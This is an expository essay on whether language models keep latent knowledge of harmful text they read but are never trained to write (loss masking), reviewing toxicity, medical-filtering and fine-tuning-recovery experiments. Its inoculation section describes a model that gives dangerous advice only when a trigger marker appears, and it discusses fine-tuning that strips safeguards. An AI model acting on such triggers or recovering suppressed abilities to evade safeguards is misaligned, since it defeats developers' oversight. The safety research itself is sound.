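# What a language model retains from harmful text it reads but is not trained to write

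## Reading without predicting: the training method and the question it raises

A large language model learns by predicting what comes next in its training text. Most of that text comes from the web, and some of it is material that developers don't want their models to reproduce, such as abuse or instructions for making weapons. Developers usually delete this material before training. A less common method, loss masking, keeps it in the training text but removes the penalty for failing to predict it, so the model uses it only as context for predicting other words. Two questions are important when choosing between these methods: whether the model still learns something dangerous from the masked text, and how easily someone could later turn that into harmful output. There is little direct evidence on either question.

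### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write a text as x_1, x_2, and so on. At position i the model takes all the earlier tokens, written x_<i, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is −log p(x_i | x_<i), the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a badly wrong one costs a lot. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, minimises the sum over all positions:

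L = −Σ log p(x_i | x_<i)

Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model reads the text and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position at each of its layers. A hidden state can draw on every earlier position, so a word at the start of a sentence can affect a prediction at the end. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how much each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the loss and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The forward pass covers all the text the model reads, but the backward pass corrects the model's predictions only at positions that carry a loss.

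In ordinary training, a model learns both to predict each token and to use that token to predict what follows. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls these the token's target role and context role. A token's own loss measures only its target role.

### The masked loss

Loss masking takes away the target role and leaves the context role alone. Each token gets a label l_i, usually from an automatic classifier, with l_i = 1 for a harmful token and l_i = 0 for any other. The loss becomes:

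L = −Σ (1 − l_i) log p(x_i | x_<i)

As an example, we treat "heron" as the harmful word in the sentence "Mia fed the heron some fish". The probabilities below are invented, the logarithms are natural, and we leave out the first word because nothing precedes it.

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | l_i | Masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fed | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
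| heron | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1 | 0 |
| some | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| fish | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Sum | | 15.71 | | 8.80 |

Ordinary training would make the model more likely to predict "heron" after "Mia fed the". The mask removes that push without adding one in the opposite direction, so the probability of "heron" changes only as a side effect of the rest of training. The model is still trained to predict "fish", with "heron" in its context, and a model that has learned that herons eat fish will predict it better than one that hasn't. The corrections for later words also pass back through the hidden state at "heron", so the sentence can teach the model something about herons even though the model is never trained to write the word.

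How much a model can learn under loss masking depends heavily on which words are masked. If the developer had labelled the whole phrase "heron some fish", training on this sentence would no longer reward the model for knowing what herons eat. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, aim for wide masks of this kind. They want their classifier to catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use a narrower mask in one experiment, covering the names of fictitious authors while training the model normally on the facts about them.

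The technique predates its use on harmful text. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, trace it to the training of Meta's Llama 2, which learned to answer questions without learning to generate them. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, used it to make training more efficient, keeping the loss only on tokens from which the model could still learn something useful. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that read an invented marker word throughout their training text but never learn to produce it.

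Wang and colleagues treat masking as one case of a general formula, which lets the developer apply any loss to the harmful tokens provided it does not encourage the model to produce them. Setting this loss to zero gives the masked loss above. The unlikelihood loss instead penalises the model for giving harmful tokens a high probability, so it discourages the model from producing them, which masking alone does not do.

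### Five training conditions

A masked model's abilities and limits mean little without comparison to models trained in other ways. Five conditions recur in the experiments.

| Condition | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | All the text | All the text |
| Loss masking | All the text | Every token except the harmful ones |
| Token removal | The text with a placeholder in place of each harmful token | Every token except the harmful ones |
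| Document filtering | Only the documents that a classifier passes | Every token in those documents |
| Unlearning | Usually all the text, then some of the unwanted text again | Usually all the text at first; later training then disrupts what it learned about the unwanted part |

The unfiltered baseline is a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way, and the other conditions are meant to produce models with less ability than it has. Under loss masking, the model reads the masked text during training but is not trained to produce it, which may be called context-only exposure.

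Rathi and Radford compared loss masking with token removal and saw a tradeoff. Masking keeps the context coherent for the harmless words that follow, but may let the model build representations of the harmful ones. Removal prevents that but leaves broken sentences ("Mia fed the [blank] some fish"). This is the most useful of the five pairs for the question here. Both conditions can use the same labels and exclude the same tokens from the loss, so the main difference is whether the model reads the harmful words. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the placeholder also degrades some of the context for harmless text.

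Document filtering is less precise because it removes harmless paragraphs along with the harmful ones beside them, and it misses a harmful sentence in a document that otherwise looks innocent. The share of documents removed can still be modest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares language models of 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without filtering, and its strong filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from the final stage.

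Unlearning modifies a model that has already been trained. The standard example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model further so that its hidden states on unwanted text move towards a random direction, while its hidden states on other text stay roughly the same. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) applies RMU to a model whose training documents had already been filtered, so its RMU figures do not describe unlearning in a model trained on the unfiltered data.

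These experiments need a target domain, which is the knowledge the developer wants the model to lack, and a retained domain, which is the knowledge it should keep. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for the target domain, with biology as the closest retained domain. Glarou and Jaggi made the same choice.

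### Dangerous knowledge and toxic style

"Harmful text" covers both dangerous knowledge and toxic style. Dangerous knowledge consists of facts and procedures, such as which materials a process needs and the order of its steps. Toxic style is a manner of writing, and an insult may contain no information. Wang and colleagues test the two separately. They use Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter to test style, and the fictitious author profiles to test facts.

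This difference matters for what a model could retain. As Rathi and Radford point out, a model trained without toxic text has still read the words that toxic text uses, but in other settings. Fine-tuning it towards a toxic style therefore probably has to change little more than which familiar words it tends to use. Much specialist medical vocabulary, by contrast, may be almost new to a model that never trained on medical text. A procedure also has to come from either the weights or the fine-tuning data, so we may learn very little about virology from a result about insults.

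*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) stresses that in fields such as virology, hazardous and benign material share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. Any classifier that assigns the labels l_i can therefore separate the two only roughly, and some of the text it labels as permitted will help with the hazardous material.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A company that serves a model through its own website can screen requests and block answers, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. Glarou and Jaggi assume an adversary who fine-tunes the model directly on text from the target domain.

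Developers already know this problem from refusal training, which teaches a finished model to decline dangerous requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, relays the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place, so a model that declines a request may still be able to fulfill it.

With loss masking there is less reason to suspect a wrapper, because the model was never trained to produce the material. But the material's absence from its output is just as uninformative. A model that wasn't trained to write certain words will seldom write them, whatever else it has learned about them. In a small example from Kosireddy and Lucas, a masked model never produced a secret trigger phrase in open-ended sampling but still reacted to the phrase when it appeared in a prompt. A developer who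 tested only open-ended samples would have missed that reaction.

### Latent capability and two ways to measure it

The developer needs to know about latent capability, an ability that a model does not show in ordinary use but that its weights make unusually easy to bring out. Almost any model will learn some chemistry from enough chemistry textbooks, and that doesn't make chemistry latent in it, so the natural comparison is with a model of the same size that never read the text in question. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the distinction as one between eliciting an ability and teaching it. There are also several ways to measure how easy an ability is to bring out. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) counts how many of a model's parameters fine-tuning has to change, and finds that hidden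 behaviours need fewer than control behaviours do. For harmful text that a model has only read, the two main measures are the linear probe and tokens to parity.

A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to a model's hidden states. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b of a hidden state h and classifies the input by whether the result is above a threshold. The experimenter fits w and b on labelled examples without changing the model. Wang and colleagues fit their probe to last-layer hidden states on 8,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and test it on 2,000 more. They score it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Rathi and Radford instead probe single tokens to classify each as medical or not.

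A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the hidden states. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, much less that the model could write a competent passage on the subject, just as recognising written Hungarian doesn't show that a person can write it.

Tokens to parity measures fine-tuning recovery, the return of a missing ability when someone briefly trains the model on examples of it. It is the number of tokens of target-domain text the model must be fine-tuned on before its loss on unseen text from that domain falls to the unfiltered baseline's. Rathi and Radford choose the learning rate that reaches parity fastest for each model, as a competent attacker would, and so do Glarou and Jaggi. Glarou and Jaggi also divide the count by the figure for a document-filtered model of the same size, which gives a reference point for judging whether recovery takes unusually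 few tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to protein models and reports the computing effort that recovery takes.

This measure is much closer to what an attacker cares about, but a low count could mean either that the ability was already in the weights or that the model learns the subject quickly from the fine-tuning text because it knows neighbouring subjects well. The target is also a loss on text, and a model can predict medical articles as well as the baseline does but still answer medical questions worse.

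The two measures can therefore give different results. A probe might separate medical from ordinary text almost perfectly in a model that needs as much fine-tuning as one that never read any medicine, or find nothing special in a model that recovers quickly. The probe also takes much less compute, and only Rathi and Radford appear to have measured tokens to parity for a loss-masked model. Glarou and Jaggi, who used the measure most recently, test token removal, document filtering and RMU, but not masking.

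### Three views

Researchers disagree about what to do with harmful training text. Wang and colleagues hold that a model can learn to recognise and understand such text by reading it without learning to produce it, so developers should keep the text and mask the loss on it. A more cautious view, based on a risk that Rathi and Radford attach to masking, is that text the model can read leaves usable knowledge in its weights, so developers should remove the harmful tokens altogether. Lee and colleagues argue that a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse precisely, so developers should teach that knowledge and control when the model expresses it.

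## The view that reading teaches recognition and not production

Wang and colleagues developed Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG) to try to avoid the drawbacks of the two usual ways of handling harmful text. If developers filter the text out, the model is bad at recognising it, which matters when companies use language models to moderate what people post. Developers who train on everything usually suppress the harmful output later by training the model on human ratings of its answers, but attackers have found ways around that.

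The case for SLUNG rests on two claims about where the training signal goes. The first is that the model has to understand the harmful words, because it needs them to predict the permitted words that come after. The second is that it doesn't learn to write the harmful words, because nothing in training rewards that.

### How later words train the states at masked ones

Language models of this kind are transformers, which process a text in layers. Write h(k, n) for the hidden state at position k after layer n, and N for the number of layers. The model computes h(k, n) from the previous layer's states at position k and at earlier positions, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier ones. It uses the final state, h(k, N), only to predict the next token.

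Write loss_j for the ordinary loss on token j. The signal that reaches a hidden state in the backward pass is then:

∂L/∂h(k, n) = Σ_{j>k} (1 − l_j) · ∂loss_j/∂h(k, n)

The left side measures how much a small change in the state would change the total loss, and training uses it to adjust the weights that produced the state. The sum covers only later tokens, because a state can't affect predictions that come before it. The factor (1 − l_j) removes the term for every harmful token.

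For the top layer the sum has a single term, because h(k, N) feeds only the prediction of token k+1:

∂L/∂h(k, N) = (1 − l_{k+1}) · ∂loss_{k+1}/∂h(k, N)

If token k+1 is harmful, the loss at position k is zero, so the top-layer state at that position gets no direct training. The lower layers there still get some training because later positions attend to their outputs.

Take the sentence "Mia fed the grey heron some fish", with the mask on "grey heron".

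| State at | Next token | What trains the top-layer state | What trains the lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | grey (masked) | Nothing | The losses on "some" and "fish" |
| grey | heron (masked) | Nothing | The losses on "some" and "fish" |
| heron | some | The loss on "some" | The losses on "some" and "fish" |

All the training in the table comes from the losses on permitted words. The core of the argument for SLUNG is that whatever the model learns to compute at "grey" and "heron", it learns because it helps to predict "some" and "fish". The mask removes the losses on harmful words, so no earlier position is trained to help predict them, and training doesn't reward the model for working out at "fed" that a heron is coming.

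The table also shows that the length of the masked stretch matters. The top-layer state at a harmful token goes untrained only if the next token is also harmful. When a single masked word sits among permitted ones, the state at that word is still trained directly to predict what follows, and the state just before it loses its training. The top layer's weights still learn from all the permitted text, because the same weights process every position.

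In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied how strong the signal that arrives through attention is in ordinary training. They split the gradient at each position into the part from that position's own next-token prediction and the part from later predictions. They then trained "myopic" models without the second part. Later positions in a myopic model can still read earlier states, but training no longer adjusts those states to improve later predictions.

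The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small transformer had to output either the current number or the sum of a sine function of each of the ten numbers before it. It did best if it computed each sine in advance, at a position whose own output didn't need it. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003 and myopic training reached 1.03. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. So later losses alone can train a model to compute something at a position where the prediction doesn't need it, and SLUNG depends on this effect.

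In real language the effect was weaker. Wu and colleagues found that models the size of GPT-2 lost little from myopic training, because the features that helped with the next word mostly helped with later words too. The part of the gradient that comes from later words became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used a model of about one billion parameters. At that size, a masked model may gain less from reshaping its states at harmful words than from learning, at the permitted words, to make better use of states it would have had anyway. Either way it learns from reading, but the two kinds of learning might leave an attacker different things to use.

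More recent evidence confirms that text can still affect a model when the loss on it is masked. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong words that fitted what came before, then masked the loss at those positions. The mask undid none of the damage to performance on clean text, although it should have undone much of it if models learned mainly by predicting. One masked model ended slightly worse than its unmasked counterpart and the other about level, though part of the reason may be that the mask also removed a tenth of the training targets. When Yuan and colleagues instead kept the loss and attached a learned flag to the wrong words in the model's input, they recovered about 40% of the lost performance. The wrong words were evidently doing harm as context, which a loss mask doesn't change. This supports the claim that models learn from text they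 only read, and it means that a developer who masks a passage shouldn't assume the passage no longer influences the model.

### The toxicity experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose it because its developers had published every stage of its training and had filtered its training corpus, Dolma, for toxicity. Pretraining a model from scratch was beyond their budget, so they went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the last 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. They replaced randomly chosen documents in those steps with about 212 million tokens of Reddit posts from 2023 that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. These posts made up about 5% of the text.

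Even a toxic post contains many harmless sentences. Wang and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score each sentence from 0 to 1, then sorted the sentences into three bands: not toxic (below 0.0001), possibly toxic, and definitely toxic (above 0.99). They compared five conditions that differ in how they treat each band.

| Condition | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) |
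|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo 1B) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Read and predicted | Absent | Absent |
| Unfiltered baseline | Read and predicted | Read and predicted | Read and predicted |
| Masked SLUNG | Read and predicted | Read only | Read only |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Read and predicted | Read and predicted | Read and penalised |

They ran each method three times, with different data orderings and different selections of posts.

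To measure production, the researchers gave each model 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They generated each continuation by always taking the most probable next token, and Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated its toxicity from 0 to 1. To measure recognition, they used the last-layer probe described earlier with comments from the CivilComments dataset, and averaged three probes per model.

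The unfiltered baseline wrote by far the most toxic text. The control wrote the least but had the worst probe score. Both SLUNG models had better probe scores than the unfiltered baseline and wrote much less toxic text. No other model in the comparison beat them on one measure without doing worse on the other.

The low-risk baseline shows that the masked model's gain didn't come only from getting used to Reddit. The baseline trained on the same kind of harmless Reddit sentences, with the toxic sentences around them deleted, and its probe score was no better than the control's. The masked model therefore had to read the toxic sentences to improve, even though it wasn't trained to predict them. This is the best evidence for the claim that reading teaches recognition.

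The masked model also beat the unfiltered baseline, which read the same posts but was trained to predict them too. This result is harder to explain. The derivation above suggests one possibility. The probe reads only the last layer, whose states serve solely to predict the next token. In the unfiltered baseline, training pushes those states towards predicting the next toxic word, which might displace a more general signal that the text is toxic. If so, the unfiltered model could hold just as much information about toxicity in a lower layer, which the probe didn't read. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the unlikelihood model also beat the unfiltered baseline, even though its training applied a loss on toxic words at the last layer.

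The results held after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Wang and colleagues trained each model on 150,000 general-purpose examples. Every model's probe score rose, and the SLUNG models still had the best combinations of recognition and low toxicity.

Masking also did not reduce general ability. A common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). On unseen Dolma text, all the retrained models scored 10.82 or 10.83. On unseen non-toxic Reddit text, the masked model had the lowest perplexity at 17.14, compared with 17.19 for the low-risk baseline, 17.41 for the unfiltered baseline and 18.78 for the control.

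The unlikelihood model did worse there, at 17.91. Its loss on a harmful token is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.001 when p is 0.001 and 2.30 when p is 0.9, so it mostly penalizes harmful words the model was already likely to write. This penalty makes the method sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a harmless sentence is mislabelled, masking only wastes a training example, but the unlikelihood loss teaches the model to avoid the sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to definitely toxic sentences, but the model still became worse at predicting ordinary Reddit posts.

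A smaller set of runs varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, in a training stretch of only 1 billion tokens. At the top of that range, toxic posts made up almost a third of what the model read. More toxic text improved recognition in both the masked model and the unfiltered baseline. It also made both of them write more toxic text, although the increase was much smaller under masking. The masked model's increase may have come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed and the model therefore learned to predict, or from harmless sentences in toxic threads that carry some of the same tone. Reading alone may also make a model slightly more likely to write such text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the size of the increase is uncertain because each setting had only one run.

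### Authors the model can describe but rarely names

The other experiment tested facts. Wang and colleagues were interested in copyright, where a developer might want a model that has learned about a protected work or character but doesn't reproduce it. They used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, so the facts couldn't have been in OLMo 1B's earlier training data. They fine-tuned the model on only the answers for three passes through the data, masking the loss on the authors' names, and then asked it the questions.

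One of the training answers says that Jaime Vasquez's noted works include "Shadows behind the Starlight" and other true crime bestsellers. When the name is masked from the loss, the model isn't trained to write "Jaime Vasquez", but it is still trained to predict the titles that follow, and the name is the best clue to them. The name only helps the model predict words that come after it. Another answer mentions an author's parents, a counsellor and a professor, before it gives her name, so the name can't help the model predict their professions.

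An answer counted as naming an author if it contained the first or last name of anyone in the dataset. GPT-4o judged whether answers were correct.

| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

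The masked model learned most of what direct training taught, but it almost never used a name. It used pronouns or rearranged its sentences instead. For example, when asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it answered that she is best known for writing books in the genre of chick lit. Wang and colleagues had expected this of the unlikelihood model, which is penalized for names, and were more surprised to see it in the masked model, where names don't contribute to the loss.

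The way models assign probabilities may explain this. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so each time training makes a permitted word more likely, it makes the alternatives, including names, less likely. In ordinary training, the losses on the names themselves counteract this effect. When those losses are removed, every answer that opens with "She" or "The" makes the model slightly less likely to open with a name. Masking the same words throughout a dataset can therefore act like a weak penalty on them.

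This experiment is good evidence that a model can learn facts attached to a word it was never rewarded for writing. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can still write the word. The original OLMo 1B used names in more than half its answers because it copied them from the questions. Copying a name from a question is one of the simplest things a language model can do, and a short round of fine-tuning is unlikely to have destroyed that ability. More likely, the masked model can still copy names but has learned an answering style that doesn't require it. A single name rate over all the questions also can't show whether the model could recall a name that the question leaves out.

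The result also doesn't carry over easily to dangerous knowledge. Here the developer masks the name and wants the model to state the facts, which it does in up to 44% of answers. With a dangerous procedure, the facts have to stay hidden. Masking the name of a toxin while training normally on the steps for making it would produce a model that describes the steps and leaves out the name. Finding out whether masking hides facts would require masking the facts and then testing whether the model states them.

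### A marker that a model reads but never predicts

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports a comparison at a much larger scale. The researchers further trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a special mode, identified by an invented marker word. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, always with the marker in its instructions. They hoped the model would connect the bad advice with the marker and behave well when the marker was absent.

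The experimenters masked the loss on the marker throughout the extra stage. To see whether this mattered, they trained a second model with the same data and settings but no mask. When they tested both without the marker, the masked model was much safer and kept slightly more of its general ability. The two models had looked equally clean before the bad-advice training. The experimenters call masking an important part of their design but say the reason it helps "remains poorly understood". Lee and colleagues also leave their marker out of the loss, in both continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

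This supports the general idea behind SLUNG, in a model about a hundred times larger than OLMo 1B. The model could still use a word as a signal after the reward for writing it was removed, and possibly got better at using it. But the mask covered only the marker. The documents also quoted AI systems giving harmful answers, and the model trained on those quotations in the ordinary way, so the comparison can't show what happens when the harmful content itself is masked.

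The same experiments also show that a model can behave well in a standard test and still be capable of the bad behaviour. Without the marker, the masked model's misalignment rate on questions like those in the bad-advice training was 0.21, against 0.49 for a model that had seen the same prompts but skipped the extra stage. When the experimenters put the marker back into the instructions, the rate rose to roughly the level of that comparison model. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the marker, raised the rate to 0.51. The bad advice came from fine-tuning and not from masked reading, so this isn't a failure of SLUNG.

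### Low output or lasting inability

Wang and colleagues say they want a model that understands high-risk text "without being able to generate it", but their experiments measure only how often the model generates such text when nobody has tried to change the model. In the toxicity test, each model also gave only its most probable continuation of each opening, so the test missed continuations that were slightly less likely.

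Some developers may only need to control what a model writes in ordinary use. This is the main concern of a company that serves a model through its own website and wants it to stop repeating protected names or personal details. Kosireddy and Lucas tested loss masking for personal information on a small model, and knew of no earlier thorough evaluation of it.

The relevant test for a model with published weights is fine-tuning on the harmful text, and no SLUNG model went through it. Nobody fine-tuned the masked toxicity model on toxic posts or the masked author model on the hidden names. The only later training in the experiments was instruction tuning on general-purpose examples, which gave the model no particular reason to become toxic. The low toxicity survived this harmless fine-tuning, but that doesn't tell us much about whether it would survive an attacker's.

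The omission matters more because Wang and colleagues call safety training based on human feedback brittle, and some of the work they cite for this removes a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. They say SLUNG is fundamentally different because the model never learns to produce the harmful text. This is a reasonable prediction from the gradient argument and could be right, but the argument only establishes that training didn't reward the model for writing the text. It doesn't establish how hard it would be to get the model to write it. The better the model has learned to represent the text, the easier that might be.

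The paper leaves resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work, on the grounds that a fair test would need control over the whole of pretraining to make sure no harmful text had leaked in. Absolute claims do need that control, but a comparative test would have been possible with the existing models. All five toxicity models share the same history up to the last 1,020 steps, so any earlier leak affects them equally. An experimenter could fine-tune every model except the unfiltered baseline on toxic posts and count the tokens each needs to match that baseline. If the masked model needed about as many as the low-risk baseline, reading would have taught it to recognise toxic text without bringing it closer to writing any. If it needed far fewer, it would have had an ability to write toxic text that was easy to bring out, despite its low toxicity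 scores.

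## The view that readable text leaves usable knowledge and should be removed

Rathi and Radford tested token removal alongside loss masking because they worry that a model trained with masking may develop "non-trivial contextual representations" of the harmful words it reads. Wang and colleagues rely on the same process to teach models to recognize harmful text. The two groups disagree about whether what a model learns this way is still harmless once other people have the weights.

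Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) raise a similar concern about private data in *Surprise Masking*. They mask the loss on strings such as passwords and account numbers, but caution that this offers no formal guarantee because a model might still learn the information through context.

### Abilities that never form

The case for removal rests on a broader argument for filtering. Rathi and Radford argue that once a base model has a capability, it is extremely hard to remove. Pretraining produces capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training mostly makes them convenient to use. Refusal training and unlearning therefore leave some of the capability for an attacker to recover. If the capability never formed, the attacker has to teach it from scratch, which takes more data and computing power.

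*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* draws the same distinction between removing a capability after pretraining and preventing it from developing. Developers of biological models have mostly chosen prevention. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals and plants) from its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

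This is a strong argument against relying on unlearning, but whether it also applies to masking depends on whether reading is enough to form the ability. If it isn't, masking prevents the ability as well as removal does and keeps the text intact. But if reading is enough, a developer who masks the text will publish a partly formed ability along with the weights and have no reliable way to take it out.

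Models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with occasional French phrases, and that researchers could then get basic French out of the model. This is a good reason to filter individual tokens, but it isn't evidence that models learn from text they only read, because GPT-2 was also trained to predict the French.

### The medical test bed

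Rathi and Radford defined their target domain, medicine, as information that could be useful in a clinic. The definition covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, medical procedures, human physiology, virology and neurology. It leaves out psychology, public health, wellness, pregnancy and non-medical genetics, so all the models trained normally on a lot of text that borders on medicine. Biology is the closest retained domain, so results there show how much a filter damages neighbouring knowledge.

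The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. In early experiments, even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary FineWeb did poorly on the relevant tests, which left little ability for a filter to visibly reduce.

The experimenters also needed a label for every token. They started with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. This tool breaks the model's hidden states into thousands of features that people can often interpret. The experimenters had language models describe the features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases.

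Running this procedure on the full training corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford applied it to a sample and trained a classifier that takes less compute to imitate it. The classifier combines two models of 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It needs both directions because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing, and the words that show which may come after it.

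The classifier's labels differ from the autoencoder's on about 11% of tokens. The autoencoder's labels also contain mistakes, so the classifier's true error rate is unknown. When the experimenters flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective.

The classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore removes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still leaves medical passages in many of the documents it keeps.

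Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They trained all six sizes with the unfiltered baseline, document filtering, loss masking and token removal.

### Loss on medical text

Their main measure before any fine-tuning is a compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C_f, reaches a certain loss on medical text. Let C_b be the amount of computation with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. Then:

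slowdown = C_f / C_b

Rathi and Radford estimate C_b from the unfiltered models' curve of loss against computation, which is nearly straight when both axes are logarithmic.

The slowdown grew with scale under both methods, and for the largest models it was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. When training text grows in proportion to model size, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The token-removal model, with 1.8 billion parameters, therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million, and the document-filtered model does about as well as an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

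Rathi and Radford plot the slowdown for loss masking but don't state a number. They say token-level filtering beat document filtering at every model size, which would put the slowdown from masking above 30 for the largest models.

In any case, loss on medical text is weak evidence about this worry. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the measure favours masking, because masking acts directly on that loss. The slowdown is good evidence that a masked model can't readily write medical text, but the worry is that it may still know what it can't write.

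One variation shows how much training to predict the text contributes. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and started the mask at different points, so the models differed only in how long they were trained to predict the medical text. Waiting until 40% of the way through training to start the mask made it about ten times less effective. Early training to predict the text evidently has effects that later masking doesn't undo. The experiment doesn't measure what reading contributes, because all of the models read the medical text throughout.

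### Multiple-choice and open questions

Multiple-choice questions are a fairer test of a masked model because it only has to pick the letter of the right answer and never has to write a medical word. Rathi and Radford first trained their largest models on about 122,000 general multiple-choice questions to teach them the format. They then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), the US medical licensing exam (MedQA-USMLE) and the medical parts of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

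The filtered models scored around chance on the two exam sets. The document-filtered model did somewhat better than the token-filtered ones on the US licensing questions and the medical parts of MMLU. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, but the filters had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

If masking had left the model with a good understanding of medicine that it couldn't express, the model should have scored above chance. Its near-chance score counts against the strongest version of the worry, but the test isn't sensitive enough to rule out a weaker one. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models were too weak for these benchmarks to show any effect of filtering, although those models had trained on all the medical text. The document-filtered model also scored near chance on the exam sets, even though it had clearly learned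 some medicine. A masked model could therefore know a fair amount of medicine and still score near chance.

For the open questions, the experimenters trained the same models to hold a conversation and gave them common health queries from the HealthSearchQA dataset. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answers were relevant, coherent and correct. According to the paper's text, the token-filtered models' answers had a quarter of the baseline's relevance and coherence and a tenth of its correctness. A figure caption instead gives a threefold drop in relevance and coherence and up to a twentyfold drop in correctness. Filtering made little difference on ordinary non-medical requests.

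The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions, including one about how adults usually get botulism, a rare and dangerous form of food poisoning.

| Condition | How adults get botulism, according to the model |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | From food contaminated with *Clostridium botulinum*, which produces a toxin |
| Document filtering | From food poisoning, with *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and *Listeria* among the causes |
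| Loss masking | From bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Token removal | From cell division that forms a new, larger cell |

The baseline model answers correctly. The document-filtered model links botulism to food but names the wrong bacteria, as one might expect after a few stray mentions in its training data. Neither token-filtered model shows any knowledge of botulism. The masked model seems to treat it as a social problem, perhaps because of how the word looks. Psychology was outside the target domain, so the model had trained on plenty of text about peer pressure.

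This is a bad answer from a model that presumably read the word "botulism" many times. The link between botulism and food is about the simplest thing the model could learn from context, since words like "canned" and "vegetables" aren't medical and it was probably trained to predict many of them. Either the model didn't learn the link or it couldn't use it to answer a question.

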